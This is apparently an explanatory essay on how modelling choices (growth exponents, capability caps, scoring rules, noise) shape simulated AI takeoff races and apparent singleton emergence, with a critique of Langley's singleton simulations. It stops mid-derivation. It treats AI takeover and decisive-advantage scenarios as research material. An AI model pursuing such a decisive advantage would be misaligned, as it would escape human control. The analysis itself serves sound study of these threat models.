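# How modelling assumptions shape simulated AI takeoff and singleton emergence

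## What takeoff simulations compute and what they call a singleton

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. The mechanism most writers have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do the research better. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called its result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines recursive self-improvement to include both a laboratory where people still do almost all the work and one where they do none. He also includes loops whose gains soon die away, so the definition does not guarantee an explosion. Ord does expect the loop to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all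 outcome more likely.

The most extreme ending of that kind is a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a planet of independent people who all follow one self-enforcing moral code. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One route he described begins when an agency gains a decisive lead through an AI breakthrough and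 uses that lead to keep everyone else from catching up.

Takeoff simulations model that route, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tied to how much extra ability a system gains when it spends its present ability on improving itself. He compares the possible returns to a nuclear pile below, just above and far above its critical point. With low returns, the gains soon level off. With returns just above the critical point, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system matters much. With high returns, one project can pull far ahead of the rest, which is called a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently high returns produce a singleton almost regardless of other conditions, because an agent that can exploit a discovery within seconds gains more by keeping it secret for those seconds than any buyer could pay. *Possibilities and Implications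 of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), describes the opposite outcome, lasting competition, in which several AI systems with different goals each hold part of the power over the world and none can destroy or control another.

Yudkowsky wanted people to turn such positions into explicit growth curves so that their consequences could be calculated. He also warned that a simulation does not usually settle an academic dispute.

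### What goes into the program

A takeoff simulation gives each competing agent a number, S, that represents its capability. A growth law determines how fast S rises given its current value. Interaction rules determine how agents affect one another, for example by drawing on a shared pool of computing power, copying each other's discoveries, or merging. In each round, the program reads every agent's S, applies the growth law and interaction rules, may add a random disturbance, and then checks whether any agent has won.

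That last check replaces Bostrom's definition with a numerical test. The winner might be the first agent to reach S = 100, an agent with ten times the capability of the runner-up, or one with more than half of the total. Such a test measures neither of the two powers in Bostrom's definition, so an agent can pass it without being able to stop any threat to its existence. The test also misses a singleton that forms because everyone adopts the same moral code, since nobody need be ahead in that case. The modeller has to argue separately that a numerical lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that would let its holder achieve complete world domination.

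It is also unclear what S measures. Ord points out that researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence for S to represent, and that recent economic models avoid the problem by tracking computational efficiency instead. He regards those as models of an efficiency explosion and thinks the intelligence explosion itself still has to be modelled. The choice of scale affects the shape of the curve. Yudkowsky observes that exponentially more computing power seems to give a fixed chess program only linear gains in Elo rating, the usual scale of playing strength. If the computing power of a machine running such a program doubled every year, its S would grow exponentially if S stood for computing power and linearly if S stood for Elo.

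### The growth law

The common choice, which modellers took over from the economics of growth, makes the rate of improvement a power of current capability:

dS/dt = k · S^q

Here k sets the general pace, and the growth exponent q sets how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1−q) times as long as the one before.

For q between 0 and 1 that factor is above 1, so every doubling takes longer than the last. S still grows without limit, but only as a power of time; at q = 0.5 it eventually grows as the square of time. At q = 1 every doubling takes equally long, which is exponential growth. When q is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time and S passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is called finite-time blow-up, and on a graph the curve climbs towards a vertical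 line.

For q above 1, integrating the law from a starting value S₀ gives

S(t) = [S₀^(1−q) − (q − 1) · k · t]^(−1/(q−1))

and the bracket shrinks to zero, sending S to infinity, at the blow-up time

T = 1 / [(q − 1) · k · S₀^(q−1)]

Take S₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per month. With q = 1.5 the blow-up comes at month 20. The three regimes look much alike at first and then part company:

| Month | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 1.5 |
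|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 19.9 | 3.98 | 7.32 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no finite value |

S only quadruples in the first half of the time to blow-up, but in the last month it grows from 400 without bound.

Notation varies between authors. Ord writes r for the exponent q. Langley, who simulates a race among self-improving agents, writes the exponent as 1 − β and credits the law to Yudkowsky. Since β = 1 − q, a positive β means growth slower than exponential, zero means exponential growth, and a negative β means blow-up. The same 1 − β appears in the economist Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, where a positive β represents discoveries getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Davidson and Houlden also use r, but for the returns to software research and development. This is a different quantity from q, although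 progress in their model also speeds up when r is above 1.

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows where an exponent above 1 might come from. If researchers working at constant speed double computing speeds every 18 months, and then start to run on the computers they are improving, the next doubling takes 18 months, the following ones take 9 and 4.5, and speeds reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky writes this as y′ = e^y, where y is the time that the researchers experience. In terms of computing speed S = e^y, this becomes dS/dt = S², the growth law with q = 2. He uses the example to argue qualitatively that research ought to go a good deal faster once researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking, and does not offer it as a forecast.

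### Why a run needs an end or a maximum

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real system's capability would become infinite. Those who use such models expect the growth law to stop fitting before the blow-up time T, because capability reaches a limit or because an effect that was too small to notice earlier becomes dominant. On this reading, T is the latest the law could stop holding, but the law can still be useful for much of the growth before then.

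A program advances in steps, and as Ord shows for any growth rule applied at fixed intervals, a finite number of steps that each add a finite amount can never add up to infinity. Running the q = 1.5 example in one-month steps, with each month's growth computed from the value at its start, gives S of about 53 at month 20, when the exact solution has no finite value. Shorter steps follow the exact solution more closely before month 20, but still give a finite value at that date. With one-month steps, the program continues past the blow-up date, and by month 38 the result is larger than about 1.8 × 10^308, the largest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can hold, so the machine stores a symbol for infinity in its place. Once two agents have reached that point, the ratio between them is undefined, and so is any winner test that depends on it.

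A modeller can deal with the blow-up in three ways. The first is to change the variable. In the example, 1/√S falls in a straight line from 1 at the start to 0 at month 20, which a computer can follow easily. This recovers the blow-up date exactly but gives no guidance about what happens afterwards, because the growth law has no meaning beyond that date. The other two ways are to end the run or to impose a maximum on S. Modellers use a maximum in two quite different ways.

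A stopping cap is a value at which the simulation ends and the modeller scores the run. A saturating ceiling is a value that limits an agent while the simulation continues and the other agents keep growing. The agent either stays at the ceiling or approaches it ever more slowly. Ord gives the textbook example of a gradual approach, the S-shaped logistic curve. Subtracting a small quadratic term from exponential growth gives dS/dt = kS − kS²/K, which produces a curve that looks exponential early on and levels off at K.

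The difference matters most when several agents are racing. Suppose the q = 1.5 example also has a rival that starts at 0.9, while the leader starts at 1. With no maximum, the exact solution takes the leader to infinity at month 20, when the rival is at about 342, so the lead is infinite. With a stopping cap of 100, the run ends at month 18 with the leader at 100 and the rival at 42. With a hard saturating ceiling of 100, the rival reaches the ceiling about a month after the leader, and they stay level. The three versions differ only in how they treat the maximum, so a reader told only that capability "had a maximum of 100" could not tell whether the race ended in a clear lead or a tie.

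### When a maximum produces an artefact

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) divides the assumptions of a simulation built from interacting agents into core ones, which the modeller believes matter for the model's purpose, and accessory ones, which the modeller adds only to make the model complete enough to run. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeller wrongly believes makes no difference. In the paper's example, a model places its agents on a grid of square cells. The squares are accessory because the modeller needed some grid and squares were convenient. If the result disappears when hexagons replace the squares, it was an artefact.

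An error, in their usage, occurs when the program differs from the model its developer believes it to be, for example when a loop skips some agents by mistake. With an artefact, the program does exactly what its developer intended, but the developer misunderstands which assumption caused the result, so checking the code line by line will not expose it. Galán and colleagues add that an artefact stops being one as soon as somebody discovers it.

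A maximum on capability can be a core or an accessory assumption. It is core if it makes a claim about the world, for instance that physics or a shortage of chips will hold every AI system below some level. The modeller then needs to give evidence for that level and for applying it to every agent. It is accessory if it is there only because capability would otherwise grow too large for the program to handle. The code that enforces the cap looks the same in both cases, and the published description may not make clear which kind it is. Galán and colleagues note that papers usually present the formal model, written in real-number mathematics, whereas the results come from an approximation that a computer could run. Modellers may add a cap when they write that approximation and leave it out of the paper as a technical detail.

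In the two-agent race, the stopping cap can determine whether a singleton forms. If the modeller counts a tenfold lead as a singleton, a cap of 100 produces none, because the leader finishes only 2.4 times ahead. With a cap of 10,000, the run lasts less than two months longer, but the leader finishes about 41 times ahead, which counts as a singleton. If the modeller chose 100 because it was a round number, and then reported that agents this closely matched do not produce a singleton, that finding would be an artefact of the cap.

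## How a capability ceiling changes the size and length of a lead

Modellers can measure a lead by its size or by its length in time. An agent with ten times its rival's capability has a large lead, but a short one if the rival will reach the same level next week. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that might pause AI development and distinguishes several such measures. The capability gap is the difference between the two countries' capabilities at a given moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could stop advancing and remain ahead. A maximum on capability can almost entirely determine the size of a lead without changing its length.

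### Two agents that do not interact

Suppose two agents grow by the same law, dS/dt = k · S^q, with q = 1.5 and k = 1. The leader starts at S = 1.1 and the follower at S = 1.0. Neither can copy the other's discoveries or take chips from a shared pool, so each grows as it would alone.

With this exponent 1/√S again falls in a straight line, here by ½ per time unit, which gives

S(t) = (S₀^(−1/2) − t/2)^(−2)

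The blow-up time is 2/√S₀, about 1.907 for the leader and 2.000 for the follower.

On a graph of 1/√S the two agents are parallel lines. They start 0.0465 apart, because 1/√1.1 is about 0.9535 and 1/√1 is 1, and they stay 0.0465 apart. Now give the program a maximum, M. When the leader arrives there, its line is at 1/√M and the follower's is at 1/√M + 0.0465. The ratio of their capabilities at that moment is

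R = (1 + 0.0465 · √M)²

| Maximum | Leader arrives | Follower's capability then | Ratio | Follower arrives | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.707 | 46.6 | 2.1 | 1.800 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 1.887 | 313 | 32 | 1.980 | 0.093 |
| 100 million | 1.9067 | 460 | 217,500 | 1.9998 | 0.093 |

Raising the maximum from 100 to 100 million makes the ratio about 100,000 times larger, but it delays the leader's arrival by only 0.2 time units and does not change the lag. If k were 0.1 per month, one time unit would be ten months, and the follower would arrive about four weeks after the leader in all three rows.

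The 217,500-fold lead lasts only four weeks because the follower, at 460, is close to its own blow-up. It climbs from 460 to 100 million in 0.093 time units, the same time it would have needed to go from 46.6 to 100 under the lowest maximum. The lead looks so large because the modeller measured it when the leader had finished the steepest part of the curve and the follower was about to start it.

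When the maximum M is large, the leader reaches it with roughly M/462 times the follower's capability. The follower's capability is about 462 at the leader's blow-up time, so it can't be higher than that when the leader reaches M. A modeller could therefore produce a millionfold lead by setting M to 462 million, without changing anything about the agents.

### Four ways to score the same race

A modeller could judge whether the leader became a singleton by which agent reaches the maximum first, whether the ratio ever passes 10, how long it stays above 10, or what the ratio is at the end. Some of the results also depend on whether M is a stopping cap or a hard saturating ceiling.

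| Test | Treatment of the maximum | M = 100 | M = 10,000 | M = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to the maximum | either | leader | leader | leader |
| Ratio ever above 10 | either | no | yes | yes |
| Time above 10 | stopping cap | 0 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| Time above 10 | saturating ceiling | 0 | 0.073 | 0.135 |
| Final ratio | stopping cap | 2.1 | 32 | 217,500 |
| Final ratio | saturating ceiling | 1 | 1 | 1 |

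The first-to-the-maximum test always produces a winner here, and would even if the leader had started at 1.0001, because it ignores the size of the lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a similar rule with human participants. Pairs played rival companies for at least five rounds and chose between safe and unsafe development. Whoever had made the most development steps after the final round achieved "technological supremacy", even with a lead of a single step. This rule is a reasonable way to give players a goal, but "supremacy" in such a design doesn't indicate how far ahead the winner was.

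Testing whether the ratio ever passes 10 does take the size of the lead into account, but the result depends on the maximum, M. By the formula for R, the ratio can pass 10 only if M is above about 2,160, so the modeller would report no singleton with a maximum of 2,000 but would report one with 2,500.

Under a saturating ceiling, raising the maximum from 10,000 to 100 million makes the peak ratio nearly 7,000 times larger but less than doubles the time the ratio spends above 10. The ratio passes 10 at t = 1.864, when the leader is at about 2,160, and drops back below 10 when the follower passes a tenth of the maximum. Raising the maximum delays that drop, but never beyond the follower's own blow-up time of 2.000, so the time above 10 can never exceed 0.136. With a stopping cap, the measured time is much too short, because the run ends while the leader is still more than ten times ahead.

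### False singletons from stopping caps

The results differ most in the final ratio. With a maximum of 10,000 and a tenfold lead as the test, the program with a stopping cap reports a singleton at t = 1.887. If the same program held the leader at the maximum and kept running until t = 1.980, it would report a tie. It reports a singleton only because it stops when the leader reaches the maximum, 0.093 time units before the follower does.

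Stopping there can still be right if an AI system at level M could prevent everyone else from continuing. The race would then end when the first system reached M, and the follower's later growth would never happen. In that case, the cap is a core assumption of the model.

Gan makes an assumption of this kind. The model's capability index runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Under Gan's main rule, first-arrival closure, the danger from both countries ends as soon as one reaches 1, for example because the winner intervenes defensively. Under the alternative, independent closure, each country continues to generate risk until it reaches 1 itself. Gan describes first-arrival closure as an assumption, not a result of the model, and reports results under both rules.

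The choice between first-arrival and independent closure changes both the estimated risk and which policy looks safest. A mutual 24-month pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe under first-arrival closure and 79% under independent closure. Gan also compares ten cases in which the follower races. Under first-arrival closure, the safest of these is a 12-month pause by the leader with continued safety research, which leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe. Under independent closure, that pause leaves a 94% chance. The safest case is then a very slow programme, in which the leader spends 0.85% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 67%.

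The slow programme gives 67% under both rules because, at that speed, the follower draws level just as the leader finishes, leaving almost no time between the two arrivals for the stopping rule to cut off. This suggests that modellers can check any capped race by finding out how long after the leader the second agent would have finished. If that time is close to zero, the stopping rule hardly matters, but if it is long, the modeller needs a reason for ending the run at the first arrival.

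A test of which agent is ahead can favour a different agent from a test of which finishes first. In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly carries on. The follower overtakes it during the pause, but the leader still reaches 1 first, at month 39.6, after restarting. Gan notes that the secret advance is decisive only if a temporary lead has value in itself.

### False equality from saturating ceilings

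A hard ceiling has the opposite fault. If every agent has the same ceiling and keeps growing until it gets there, the final ratio is 1 for any starting values. The run with a maximum of 100 million ends at that ratio, although the leader was at one point 217,500 times as capable as the follower. Equality at the end of a long enough run is therefore not evidence that competition prevents singletons, because the ceiling guarantees it.

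Real limits may differ between developers. Ord lists several places where an intelligence explosion might level off. Some limits, such as those of intelligence itself, would apply to all developers. Others could differ between rivals because they come from a particular kind of hardware or algorithm, the available training data, or weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Ord therefore leaves open whether all explosions end at the same level.

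If the leader and follower in this example have separate ceilings, the follower can overtake the leader. With a ceiling of 10,000 for the leader and 20,000 for the follower, the follower passes the leader at t = 1.980 and finishes with twice the leader's capability. The final ratio equals the ratio of the ceilings, so the 10% head start has no effect on it.

Agents that end up equally capable may still differ in what they own. The essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a country that is far ahead in technology and has 90% of world output. If it reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the other countries catch up. If it first uses its lead to take the resources of the solar system, its advantage becomes permanent. A simulation that tracks only S would record a tie in both cases.

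A limit on the percentage growth rate can make a large ratio between the agents permanent, whereas a limit on capability level eventually makes them equal. Ord thinks each round of the self-improvement loop probably has a minimum duration, which could keep the growth rate below a fixed percentage. In the example, the growth rate is √S per time unit. Suppose it cannot exceed 10, the rate an agent has at S = 100. Each agent then grows exponentially once it reaches that level, with the follower still 0.093 time units behind. The ratio settles at e^(10 × 0.093), or about 2.5. With a limit of 100, it settles at about 11,000.

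### Why the lag does not depend on the maximum

Exponential growth shows the same problem with stopping caps more plainly. If q = 1 and everything else stays the same, the leader's capability is 1.1 · e^t and the follower's is e^t, so the ratio is always 1.1. The leader reaches 100 at t = 4.51 and the follower at t = 4.61, a lag of ln 1.1, or about 0.095. With a maximum of 100 million, they arrive at 18.33 and 18.42, with the same lag. A program that stops at the cap and labels the first arrival a singleton still reports one, although the follower has 91% of the leader's capability, as it has from the start.

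The lag is constant for a general reason. An agent growing at the rate f(S) needs dS/f(S) of time for each small gain dS. Ord adds these times up to get the time an agent takes to climb from S₀ to any higher level:

t(M) = ∫ dS/f(S), from S₀ to M

The follower first has to climb from 1.0 to 1.1. From there it repeats the leader's path exactly, so the part of the integral from 1.1 to M is the same for both agents and cancels when one subtracts the leader's time from the follower's. What remains is

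lag = ∫ dS/f(S), from 1.0 to 1.1

and M does not appear in it. This holds for any law that keeps capability growing, including laws that are not powers of S.

It also explains why the ratio does depend on M. The follower's curve is the leader's curve shifted right by one lag, so the ratio is the factor by which the curve rises during one lag. That factor is larger where the curve is steeper, and the maximum, M, determines which part of the curve the modeller looks at.

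| Growth exponent q | Lag | Ratio at M = 100 | Ratio at M = 10,000 | Ratio at M = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 1.01 | 1.001 | 1.00001 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.093 | 2.1 | 32 | 217,500 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 10.1 | 910 | 9.1 million |

The lag is nearly the same in every row. Near S = 1, all four laws give a growth rate of about 1 per time unit, so the follower needs slightly less than 0.1 time units to make up its initial shortfall of 0.1. The ratios differ widely. When q is below 1, a higher maximum makes the agents look closer together, because percentage growth keeps slowing and the follower's fixed delay matters less and less, while for q above 1 it makes them look further apart without limit.

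Forethought illustrates the same contrast with national economies. If the output of the United States is eight times that of Britain and both grow exponentially at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Under the essay's hyperbolic law (q = 2), the larger economy grows faster in percentage terms and eventually produces more than 99% of the total. Forethought regards this simple version as unrealistic, mainly because countries trade and copy technology. The 99% result is also weak because, as the table shows, an economy that is 10% larger reaches that share only if growth continues far enough up the curve before something stops it.

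### When the lag does change

The maximum cancels out of the lag only if both agents follow the same growth law. If both grow exponentially from 1, but at rates of 1.1 and 1.0, the slower one reaches 100 about 0.42 time units after the faster one, and 100 million about 1.67 time units after it. A persistent difference in growth rates therefore makes the lag depend on the maximum.

The law must also be the same at every date, but in Gan's model it changes because each country's stock of computing power grows whatever else the country does. Gan considers a follower that has as much computing power as the leader, copies nothing from it, and is six months behind when the leader halts. The follower catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because it makes the same progress with more computing power than the leader had. If both countries first pause for a year with the same capability gap, and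 the follower then secretly restarts, it needs 2.4 months. If they pause for two years, it needs 1.2 months.

Copying, by contrast, makes the catch-up time longer than the calendar lag. The follower in Gan's main calibration is also six months behind, but it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. That contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. The calendar lag and the catch-up time are separate quantities, although both equal 0.093 in the two-agent example.

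The size of a gap on Gan's index is also a poor measure of its length in time. The full-speed path from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and the first half of the index takes about 15 of them. A system six months behind on that path would trail the leader by 0.06 at the start and by about 0.7 when the leader reached 1.

### Hard clips and smooth slowdowns

Real limits would more likely slow an agent down before it reaches the maximum than stop it abruptly there, as a hard clip does. Under a hard clip with q = 1, the ratio stays at 1.1 until the leader reaches the maximum. Under logistic growth, the ratio falls to about 1.05 by the time the leader reaches 50% of the maximum, and to about 1.01 by the time it reaches 90%.

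For faster growth Ord suggests the same device, subtracting a small multiple of the square of the growth law. With q = 1.5 this gives

dS/dt = S^1.5 − S³/K

Here growth stops where S^1.5 equals K, not where S equals K, so a plateau of 10,000 requires K to be one million. If a modeller set K to 10,000, the plateau would be about 464, and the ratio would never come near 10.

Solving this equation for the two agents, with the plateau at 10,000, gives the following comparison:

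| Measure | Hard clip | Smooth slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio | 32 | 21 |
| Time above 10 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Lag | 0.093 | 0.093 |

The highest ratio of leader to follower falls by a third because the leader starts to slow down while the follower is still speeding up. The ratio peaks when the leader is at about 85% of the plateau. The two measures of time hardly change, though the lag can change slightly if the plateau is low enough to slow the agents from the beginning. With logistic growth and a plateau of 100, for instance, the lag is about 1% longer than without a ceiling.

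A smooth ceiling also makes the first-to-the-maximum test unusable as stated, because in the exact solution no agent ever reaches the plateau. The modeller has to choose a threshold just below it. With the threshold at 99% of the plateau, the leader is 16 times ahead, half the figure for the hard clip. A reader might take this ratio for a property of the agents, but it also depends on the shape of the slowdown and the choice of threshold.

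### Scoring a lead by its length

Some models measure a lead in time instead of as a ratio. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories race for a prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, a rate of 0.075 per month. At that rate, the four-week lag in the two-agent example would multiply the leader's odds by about 1.07, giving it a 52% chance of beating the follower, whether the maximum capability was 100 or 100 million.

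That seems a more sensible description of a 10% head start than "217,500 times ahead", but it depends on the value of a month's lead, which nobody has measured. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* sets this value so that three racing laboratories each spend half their computing power on research. Halving it cuts that share to 8%, lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 29.4 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling it raises the share to 95%, shortens the takeoff to 14.6 months and raises the probability to 81%. A modeller who scores leads by time therefore has to justify the value of a month's lead instead of the maximum.

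## A model in which one agent always wins, and its capped trials

Nathan Langley's *The Singleton Attractor* (May 2026) combines a proof that one agent must pull away from the rest with simulations that stop at a cap on capability. Langley, a physics undergraduate at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro who works independently, argues that wherever competing agents can improve themselves, one intelligence will inevitably dominate in the long run. An earlier post, *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, reports many of the simulations and makes a stronger claim about noise. In the paper, Langley withdraws that claim and warns that the cap inflates the apparent rate at which singletons emerge. The size of that effect depends on the growth exponent and the noise, and a short formula gives it for a simple version of the model.

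### The equations

Agent i grows at the rate

dS_i/dt = r_i · S_i^(1 − β(S_i))

where r_i is its share of a common pool of resources:

r_i = S_i^α / (S_1^α + … + S_N^α)

The coupling exponent α sets how strongly an agent's share of resources rises with its capability. At α = 1, an agent twice as capable as its rival gets twice the resources. Langley bases this link on Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that a capable system will seek resources because they help with almost any goal.

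In Langley's model, β depends on capability. Below a threshold T, β is positive, so the growth exponent q is less than 1. Above T, β is negative, and in the main runs it levels off at −0.3, which makes q = 1.3. The change from positive to negative follows a smooth S-shaped curve. In the standard two-agent race, the leader starts 10% ahead, at 1.1 against 1.0.

Langley also appeals to competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that when two species live on the same resource, the one that grows slightly faster eventually displaces the other. On its own, this produces a singleton slowly. If two agents grow exponentially at rates of 1.01 and 1.00, the ratio between them takes 230 time units to reach 10, and by then each has grown by a factor of about 10^100. An exponent above 1 produces large leads much sooner.

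### How the proof works

The theorem concerns finite-time separation, in which the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's passes every finite number before a fixed date. The leader starts with a small advantage, gets the larger share of the pool and reaches T first. Its exponent is then above 1, so its capability goes to infinity at some finite time. The follower is still below T at that time, and its growth there is at most exponential, so its capability is finite and the ratio also goes to infinity.

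For example, suppose the leader of two agents is at S = 3 with an exponent of 1.3. It holds at least half the pool because it is ahead, so it blows up within 1/(0.3 × 0.5 × 3^0.3), or about 4.8 time units. In that time, a follower with at most half the pool and an exponent no higher than 1 can grow at most elevenfold.

Most of the conclusion comes from Langley's assumption A4, that the threshold is reachable and β stays negative above it. *Godlike Causal Eventuality* compares two runs at time 6.8, in which the leader was 1.55 times as capable as the follower with β flat and 19,336,447 times as capable with the threshold in place. Langley also found large separations between agents that drew on separate resources, so the result does not require the shared pool.

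A negative β is not enough to guarantee a blow-up. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which Langley regards as the closest earlier formal treatment, uses the Osgood condition, which is met when the time needed to climb from the present level to infinity, the integral of dS/f(S), is finite. The growth law dS/dt = S · ln S fails this test. Its β is negative for every S above 2.72 but moves back towards zero as S rises, and the integral is infinite, so the agent never blows up. Starting from 3, it still reaches 10^8 in 2.8 time units, compared with 2.4 for an agent with a fixed exponent of 1.3. A program that stopped at 10^8 would show two very similar explosions, although only the fixed-exponent agent satisfies the theorem. Langley's own curve passes the test because β settles at −0.3.

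In reality, β might not stay negative. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a research paradigm with a finite frontier. Progress gets harder without limit as capability nears the frontier, while the gain from better AI researchers stays bounded, so self-amplifying growth starts, runs for a while and dies away. The paper does not treat the frontier as a final ceiling, since a scientific breakthrough may move it outwards. But if growth in Langley's model died away like this, the leader's growth would never blow up and the theorem would not apply.

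The effect on the lead can be large. For example, if two agents that don't interact start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0, and the exponent is 1.3 up to S = 1,000 and 0.5 beyond it, the leader is never much more than twice as capable as the follower, and the ratio then falls back towards 1.

### Does the follower stay below the threshold?

The proof also assumes that the follower is still below T when the leader's capability blows up. It uses this assumption only to ensure that the follower's capability is finite at that point. The assumption can easily fail in a close race.

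Suppose T is 3, α is 1, and the exponent is exactly 1 below T and 1.3 above it. Dividing one agent's growth equation by the other's eliminates time and relates the two capabilities directly. When the leader reaches 3, the follower is at 2.36. The follower crosses 3 when the leader is at only about 5.1. By the time the leader's capability goes to infinity, the follower has reached 5.17.

The ratio still becomes infinite even though the follower crossed the threshold, so for finite-time separation it is enough to assume that the leader blows up strictly before the follower. This weaker assumption is also a weaker description of a singleton, because a follower that has crossed T may blow up soon after the leader, while one stuck below T never will. In the pair of non-interacting agents with q = 1.5, the lead became infinite when the follower was only 0.093 time units from its own blow-up.

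This example also suggests where the figure of 19,336,447 comes from. Langley's noise trials use a cap of 10^8, and 10^8 divided by 5.17 is about 19.3 million. The threshold is too simplified to expect such a close match, but the match suggests that the leader had hit the cap while the follower was at about 5. If so, the size of the lead mostly reflects the cap, though the comparison with the flat-β run still shows that the threshold matters.

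### What 200 wins out of 200 show

Langley ran 200 trials without noise, each with ten agents, and the initial leader won every one. The weakest agents always dropped out first. *Godlike Causal Eventuality* presents this as a check that the program works and calls the result unsurprising.

No other result was possible, because the starting values determine the winner. Every agent follows the same law, so two agents with equal capability would have equal shares and grow equally fast. A follower that caught up with the leader would therefore stay level with it, and in an exact solution it cannot catch up in finite time. The program's discrete steps also preserve the order, because each step adds more to a more capable agent than to a less capable one.

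Under these assumptions followers win 0% of the time, and more trials would add nothing. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 200 trials that followers win at most 1.5% of the time. That figure comes from a rule for independent random trials, which says that an event that never occurs in n trials has a probability below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Followers could win if some agents had better growth laws than others, or found ways to obtain resources that their capability did not predict, but these trials contain no such agents and so can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

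The count is still useful as a test of the code, because a follower's win would have exposed an error, such as a loop that updated one agent's share before another's.

A second set of runs supports a similar reading. In the formula Langley fitted to them, the time the leader takes to get ten times ahead is proportional to N^0.96, where N is the number of agents. This is close to the proportionality to N that the sharing rule implies by itself, since each of N closely matched agents starts with about 1/N of the pool and grows about N times more slowly than it would with the whole pool. In the same fit, doubling the initial gap shortens the time by only about a tenth.

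### The noise trials

Langley made the winner uncertain by adding multiplicative noise, in which random shocks are proportional to an agent's capability, and ran 300 trials at each noise level σ. A run that reached the cap of 10^8 counted as a singleton.

| Noise σ | Initial leader won | Runs scored as singletons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | all |
| 0.079 | 74% | all |
| 0.234 | 58% | all |
| 1.000 | 47% | all |

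At σ = 1, the initial leader won 47% of trials, which is within sampling error of 50%. Every trial at every noise level still produced a singleton, and *Godlike Causal Eventuality* concluded that noise determines which agent becomes the singleton but not whether one emerges.

By the 3/n rule, the failure rate at each noise level is below 1%. This bound is informative because the trials are random, but it applies only to the event the program recorded and to the noise levels Langley tried, the highest of which was 1. Reaching 10^8 is also different from blowing up, since an agent that reached it might have fallen back if the run had continued.

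Scoring by ratio would also have a problem, because at high noise a tenfold lead is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Noise alone nearly always produces such a lead. Suppose two equally capable agents do not grow and receive independent shocks with σ = 1. The logarithm of their ratio then follows a random walk, and in about 99% of runs one agent becomes ten times as capable as the other at some point within 10 time units. With σ = 0.234, this happens in about 6% of runs.

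The paper replaces the claim that singletons form at every noise level with Theorem 7.1, which treats blow-up under noise as probabilistic.

### Why strong noise can prevent a blow-up

Write b for q − 1, the amount by which the growth exponent exceeds 1, and suppose for now that b is constant and that the agent keeps a fixed share r of the pool. With multiplicative noise the growth law becomes

dS = r · S^(1+b) dt + σ · S dW

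Here dW stands for the tiny random increments of Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of continuous noise.

Noise of this kind drags a typical run downwards although it is as likely to push up as down. An agent that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends at 75% of where it began. In continuous time, the drag on ln S is σ²/2 per time unit, while self-improvement adds r · S^b. The two balance at

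S* = (σ²/2r)^(1/b)

ln S tends to fall below this break-even capability and rise above it, and it rises faster the further the agent gets. With b = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the break-even capability is 1 for σ = 1 and about 102 for σ = 2. An agent with a starting capability of 3 therefore starts above break-even when σ = 1, but needs a run of good luck to reach it when σ = 2.

Feller's test, a general criterion for problems of this type, determines whether a noisy process can blow up at all (*Distribution of the time to explosion for one-dimensional diffusions*, 2013). *Finite Time Explosion of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024) distinguishes processes that certainly blow up, those that certainly do not, and those that do so with positive probability but not certainty. It also gives an example in which strong noise prevents an explosion that the growth law alone would produce. The law above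 belongs to the third group, since its probability of blowing up is above 0 and below 1 however small the noise.

### The blow-up probability

The exact probability takes a few steps. The first is to separate the noise from the growth. Without any growth, an agent starting at 1 would follow G(t) = exp(σW − σ²t/2), where W is the Brownian motion. Writing S = G · Y gives an equation for Y that has no noise term of its own:

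dY/dt = r · G^b · Y^(1+b)

This is the familiar power law with a speed that varies as G rises and falls. Its solution from a starting capability S₀ is

Y^(−b) = S₀^(−b) − b · r · ∫G^b dt

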